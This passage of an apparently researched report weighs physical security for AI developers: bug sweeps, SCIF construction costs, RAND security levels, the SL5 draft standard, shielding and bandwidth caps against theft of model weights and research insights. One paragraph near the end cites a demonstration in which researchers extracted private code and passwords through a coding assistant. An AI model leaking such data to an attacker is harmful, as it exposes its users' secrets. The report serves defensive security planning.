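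The time a device survives depends on how often a company searches as well as how well. If sweeps happen every T days, and each has a probability q of finding the device, a device planted at a random time works on average for

T × (1/q − 1/2) days

A quarterly sweep that finds 90 percent of devices leaves the average device in place for 55 days. A weekly check of sockets and furniture that finds only 20 percent leaves it for about 32. But the formula overstates the benefit of frequent checks because it treats each search as independent. If a weekly check cannot detect a device, repeating the check will not help, and only the specialist sweep can find it. A company therefore needs both, and can estimate q by hiding harmless dummies and counting how many the team finds.

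Only teams that the US government runs or sponsors may sweep a SCIF. An AI company with no classified contract has to hire a commercial team. The dummy devices are also a good way to judge whether that team is worth its fee.

Officials inspect each SCIF at least every five years, and its security officer inspects it every year. The reports go to the official who accredited the room and stay in the room's files, so outsiders can't tell how often finished rooms fail. The failures that are publicly known come mostly from historical accounts, such as that of the Moscow typewriters.

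### Cost and delay

Most published cost figures come from industry. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a trade article, gives an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At that price, a 500-square-foot meeting room costs $175,000 to $500,000, and a 20,000-square-foot office floor costs $7 million to $20 million. Fisher says a compliant area costs several times as much as ordinary office space. A law passed by the U.S. Congress (2025) calls for an official estimate of what compliance will cost. The estimate goes to the congressional intelligence committees, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51* on the Senate's version of the bill, so the public may never see it.

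The requirements are also changing. A January 2025 memo required American SCIF owners to meet the current rules by the end of 2028, and law firms prepared clients for shielding in walls, ceilings and doors. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an article by the real-estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that on May 4, 2026, the government withdrew the requirement for compliance plans that this timetable depended on. The 2021 specifications remain in force until a revision appears, and existing rooms may have to meet the new version.

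Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, construction and accreditation take 12 to 24 months or longer. Industry members of NISPPAC put accreditation alone at 12 to 18 months. An AI company that handles no classified information can skip accreditation and finish sooner, but then no government official checks the work. It should at least pay someone other than the builder to run the sound and shielding tests.

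*Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) warns that retrofitting an existing office may cost more than a complete rebuild, that tenants need the landlord's consent, and that nobody can work in the space during the renovation. A prefabricated room avoids some of these problems, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center cautions that manufacturers' claims to meet SCIF standards may be inaccurate. Even a well-made room needs testing after installation, because the builder may have cut new holes for air and power.

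## Expert judgement on what AI offices and compute sites need

Nobody has published evidence that soundproofing or shielding has stopped anyone from spying on an AI company, so developers deciding whether to build soundproofed or shielded rooms rely on specialists' opinions. Those opinions draw on government practice, known cases and experience that the specialists often can't discuss. The specialists agree on most everyday precautions but disagree about expensive building work.

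### How RAND questioned its experts

For its 2024 report on AI model weights, RAND listed ways to steal them and had experts judge which of the five classes of attacker could use each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did the same for algorithmic insights, with twenty specialists. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. Four were security engineers, four led security teams, three knew how intelligence services target people, three specialized in hardware and two managed security products. The other four specialized in supply-chain attacks, radio attacks, AI research and AI safety, with one in each field.

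Participants answered yes-or-no worksheets on whether each attack method was feasible and whether defenses could stop it, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. Comparing the attackers' scores with the defenders' showed where a draft security level was too weak or stricter than necessary. Eight participants also gave 45-minute interviews.

Adding up yes-or-no answers shows how many experts think an attack is possible, but not how easy they think it is. A method that all 20 experts think is barely possible would score higher than one that 12 think is easy and eight think is impossible. The people voting on compromising emanations were judging outside their field, except for the radio specialist and perhaps the three hardware specialists. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix contains none, so readers can't see how close any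 vote was.

The panel thought several methods feasible even for a lone amateur, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems, tricking staff and learning from former employees. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes. The panel still considered human sources the most serious threat.

The evidence for the three surveillance methods that the 2026 report added is uneven. For watching from outside, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 1980 court case in which American drug agents used a telescope to read labels on containers in an apartment across the street. For listening from outside, they cite a manufacturer's specifications, not a test, for a handheld microphone with a stated range of 150 meters. In open air, a voice that measures 60 dB at one meter measures only about 16 dB at 150 meters, far below street noise. A good microphone array can make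 up some of the difference.

### What RAND's levels mean for a building

RAND's security levels for insights are cumulative, and measures covering windows first appear at ISL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. At that level, the company removes windows or adds film, blinds or partitions so that nobody outside can see screens, whiteboards or papers. Staff also clear their desks and don't leave notes on conference-room whiteboards.

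Protection against eavesdropping starts at ISL4, the level meant to defend against an ordinary operation by a leading state. People discuss extremely sensitive insights only in acoustically isolated rooms, and the company masks sound at the windows. It puts radio shielding around key servers, training clusters or secure meeting rooms, and installs sensors to detect unexplained transmissions. At ISL5, it builds to SCIF standards, bans remote work on insights and may require some researchers to live on site.

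It makes sense to deal with visual spying before eavesdropping, because photographing a whiteboard is easier than recovering speech from outside. But although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count microphones planted indoors among their new attack methods, the measures they add at ISL3 and ISL4 don't include regular searches of meeting rooms. Acoustic isolation would not have stopped the recorder found at OpenAI, because it was inside the room.

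Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave it to the developer to decide which of its insights deserve protection. They note that a developer might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights.

### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues go further and try to specify an entire protected site. They wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together about 100 security specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the draft, from March 2026, therefore concentrates on work that takes years to arrange. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled a talk on the draft for a July workshop on AI data centers.

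The draft divides buildings into Red Zones, where staff or machines can reach protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Red Zone walls must meet Sound Group 3 or 4, the two soundproofing grades for SCIFs. Red Zones may have windows only where a safety code requires them, and the windows must be shielded and impossible to open. TEMPEST measures include radio shielding around the zone and separate power conditioning, so that a spy can't learn anything from the power line. The draft bans all wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing.

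An office in San Francisco could join the protected network, but only if it were a Red Zone too. The restrictions would disrupt work far more there than at a compute site. Researchers inside could not hold video calls with colleagues elsewhere. Only people who had passed the highest of five levels of vetting could enter without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer that fears only the theft of weights and keys can apply fewer of the SCIF rules than one that also wants to protect its insights. This is sensible, because soundproofing a server hall protects very little.

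| Concern | RAND's ISL3 | RAND's ISL4 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheard talk | No added soundproofing | Isolated rooms for the most sensitive talk; masking at windows | Sound Group 3 or 4 around every Red Zone |
| View from outside | Film, blinds, partitions or no windows | Also privacy filters on exposed screens | No windows unless a safety code requires them |
| Radio emissions | No added shielding | Shielding around selected rooms or racks | Shielding around every Red Zone, plus shielded racks for weights |
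| Devices | Company devices only for AI research | No Wi-Fi in secure facilities; no outside devices in some areas | No wireless devices, cameras or microphones |

The draft protects the weights themselves mainly by limiting bandwidth. The weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines within the protected network, and the hardware restricts how much data can leave each enclave. This restriction works even if nobody notices a theft.

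Thiergart and colleagues haven't chosen a figure for the cap. If a developer wanted the theft of a trillion one-byte weights to take ten years, the cap would be about 25,000 bits per second. A thief who compressed the weights to 1.15 bits each would need only about 17 months, so the developer would have to set the cap lower. Even a lower cap would do little to protect insights. At 25,000 bits per second, a thief could take 50,000 lines of code in about 11 minutes and a plain-text transcript of an hour's conversation in about 17 seconds.

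The cap also restricts the developer, because larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. One speculative solution in the draft is for sites to exchange updates once a day on drives carried between them.

### What the draft leaves open

Three of the draft's open questions concern physical surveillance. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone should fall into, meaning how close they should assume a spy can get. They haven't decided whether shielded racks need to meet the full NSA specification or a weaker one. They also ask whether a company gets any real assurance from certifying its own building.

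The answer to the first two questions depends on who controls the space around the racks. Kuhn's estimates call for 40 dB more shielding when the spy's antenna is right beside the shield than when it is 30 meters away. A developer could justify the weaker specification if it owns its hall and checks everyone who enters, but not if it rents space in a shared data center, where another tenant's equipment may be a few steps away. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies already lease space under the same roof, and that an attacker could plant a spying device nearby or alter the hardware. They make this sound too easy because they overlook locked cages and guards, but another tenant could put an antenna beside the developer's cage without breaking into it.

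Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or a site manager decides on certification. Either one works for executives who want the building open, a conflict of interest that a government inspector doesn't have. Government accreditation, however, is slow and covers only classified work. An outside firm with the right to publish a failed result would be a reasonable compromise, although the draft doesn't propose one.

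### A data center that only runs models

A site is easier to protect if it does less. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities built only for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions. The design splits the site into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. The most critical components would be small and built for a single purpose, so that engineers could prove mathematically that these components behave as specified.

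The site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. RAND argues that developers could build such sites now with proven technology, but it also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so the complete system is still untested.

This approach suits weights much better than research, because a laboratory that changes its software every day can't run on a site whose software is fixed. The design would still reduce the problem, because a model copy serving sensitive users would no longer have to share a building with researchers and their experiments.

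The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a first public draft from July 2026, sets out threats, gaps and basic recommendations.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies STPA, a method engineers developed for safety, to protecting an AI data center against a state. An analyst starts from the losses the owner can't accept and works back to the controls that would prevent them, instead of asking a panel to vote on a list of attacks. Comer and Young found that the method helped settle some security debates and that subject experts still had to supply accurate detail. STPA therefore makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it still depends on expert judgment.

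### A more alarmed view

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, think the danger is more immediate. They run Gladstone AI, an American firm that works on AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and staff at AI companies. They conclude that all the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party already has access. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reported their finding that neither the data centers nor the companies could stop a state from stealing model weights.

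In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data center with former operators. One of the operators described an attack costing no more than $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Harris and Harris also worry about the small controllers that let administrators manage servers remotely. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70 percent of these controllers. A former intelligence official told the pair that the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from the mine to installation.

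They spoke to five times as many people as RAND's panel, but they didn't publish ratings or say how many interviewees agreed on each point. They also, understandably, removed the technical details of many attacks, so readers have to take the severity on trust. Much of the public evidence for their claim about penetration concerns hacking and insiders, such as phishing emails sent to OpenAI staff and a former Google engineer who took trade secrets. That evidence supports the RAND panel's ranking of human sources first, but it has little bearing on bugs or emanations.

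Their most useful advice for the dispute over shielding is to set up a single GPU or a group of eight with a simulated network, have former operators try to break in, and fix the problems before building anything larger. Such a trial could also help answer the question about racks in the SL5 draft, because testers could measure what an antenna picks up through each grade of shielding.

### The dispute over cost

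On RAND's panel, some conventional cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of soundproofing and shielding, while most intelligence specialists insisted on them. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the two camps generally didn't dispute that the threat was real or that strong security was expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the price to a particular company.

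The panel's own ratings give a cybersecurity specialist a strong argument for spending money on logins, monitoring and vetting rather than shielding. If an amateur can get in with an exposed password, and a recruited employee can explain the whole project, a state has no reason to use an antenna. Most laboratory thefts of weights needed a probe beside an opened chip, and nobody has publicly documented a spy reading an AI company's machines from outside.

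An intelligence specialist would reply that once a company has fixed its passwords, attackers will turn to the neglected wall as the easiest way in, and rebuilding that wall may take two years. The lack of public cases proves little, because well-resourced state operations rarely become public. American inspectors missed the altered typewriters in Moscow for years, and an AI company with less experienced inspectors could be losing secrets the same way now.

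The cybersecurity specialist replies that the KGB controlled the city around the embassy, while a foreign service in California has to avoid the FBI and can more easily recruit somebody. The specialist adds that if the absence of known cases never counts against a threat, that reasoning would justify any defense at any price, which doesn't help a company decide what to buy first.

A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris, as a personal guess, that the company's leaders expected little punishment for bad security and feared falling behind if they improved it. If a theft mostly harms the public, a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on security. This is a reason for governments to require or pay for protection, but it doesn't show that shielding is the right protection.

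There is less to disagree about when each measure is priced separately. Door seals, masking noise, blinds, phone lockers and a meeting room away from the outside walls cost little. They also stop casual eavesdroppers, so a company may want them even if it doubts that a state would spy on it with an antenna. Shielding a few racks that hold cryptographic keys and model weights costs more but doesn't disturb most staff. The intelligence specialists' case is weakest for shielding whole office floors, because that costs the most and people can carry the same information out in their heads.

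### Whether research talk needs an embassy-grade room

An embassy-grade room would go beyond an ordinary SCIF, with vetted builders, guarded materials and full radio shielding. The argument for one is that an insight can be short enough to say in a sentence, and neither encryption nor a bandwidth cap protects speech.

A single secure room costs little compared with what it might protect. A 500-square-foot SCIF at the top of the published price range costs $500,000, or $50,000 a year over ten years. If the theft of an insight would cost a developer $100 million, the room pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that theft by 0.05 percentage points. A 20,000-square-foot office floor at the same price per square foot would have to lower it by 2 percentage points. Embassy-grade construction would cost more than this, and neither calculation includes the time that staff would lose.

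The benefit also depends on how long an insight would otherwise stay secret, which may be only weeks. Historically, the computing power needed for a given result has halved every eight months, so a technique that saves 30 percent is worth about four months of the field's average progress. Publication or a product release can shorten that advantage, since outsiders can work out some techniques from how a model behaves. A room that takes a year or more to build can protect later insights but not current ones.

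People also take insights with them when they leave. If 50 researchers know a method and a tenth of them change jobs each year, five people a year leave with it, however well the building is shielded. A bug is still worse in some ways, because it records everyone in the room, including what they plan to do next, without the company knowing. A departing researcher remembers only part of the work and has signed a confidentiality agreement.

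Restrictions on what staff can discuss hinder research more than the building does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a fictional researcher who needs to know how another team's training method depends on the choice of data. With ordinary security, the researcher opens the other team's files and reads the whole method. At ISL2, the other team's leader provides a summary. At ISL5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the method, and two people carry an approved summary between buildings on a drive. The fictional spy and the researcher both learn much less, and the teams miss a chance conversation that might have improved both projects.

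For most research talk, a developer should have a few well-built inner rooms, at about the standard of Sound Group 4, with no phones or spare electronics and with frequent physical checks. Embassy-grade construction makes sense only for a developer that expects a top-priority state operation, has already dealt with weak logins and insiders, and has secrets likely to stay valuable for years. Few conversations meet all three conditions. If a company hasn't dealt with weak logins and insiders, an embassy-grade room would still leave its talk exposed to the people most likely to leak it.

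### When agents do the research

AI agents may also change where the secrets are. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Agents work through files, code and written messages, so a growing share of research would be recorded in full on servers and never discussed in a meeting room.

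Thiergart and colleagues therefore name a developer close to fully automated AI research as a main user of their standard. In their design, agents run experiments in confined environments on the protected network, outside the Weight Enclaves. To save bandwidth, they suggest that the strongest models could send high-level experiment plans out of the enclave for weaker models to carry out. These plans record insights in compact form. They stay on the protected network, but the bandwidth cap no longer protects them, so the network outside the enclaves also needs strong protection against theft.

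Agents can also undermine the separation between teams, since an assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal one team's work to another, or to an attacker who has taken over a single account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers extracted private source code and passwords through GitHub's coding assistant. Their ISL4 bans assistants that run on an outside company's servers, but an internal assistant still needs the same access limits as the person using it.

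Some of the most valuable conversations will probably remain even as less research happens in speech. People still have to decide which results matter and what to try next, and a spy who overhears those decisions doesn't have to search through thousands of failed experiments. Each spoken sentence may therefore become more valuable. This favors securing a few rooms well over soundproofing a whole floor. Building an office floor to SCIF standards assumes that people will still be doing research there in ten years, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.
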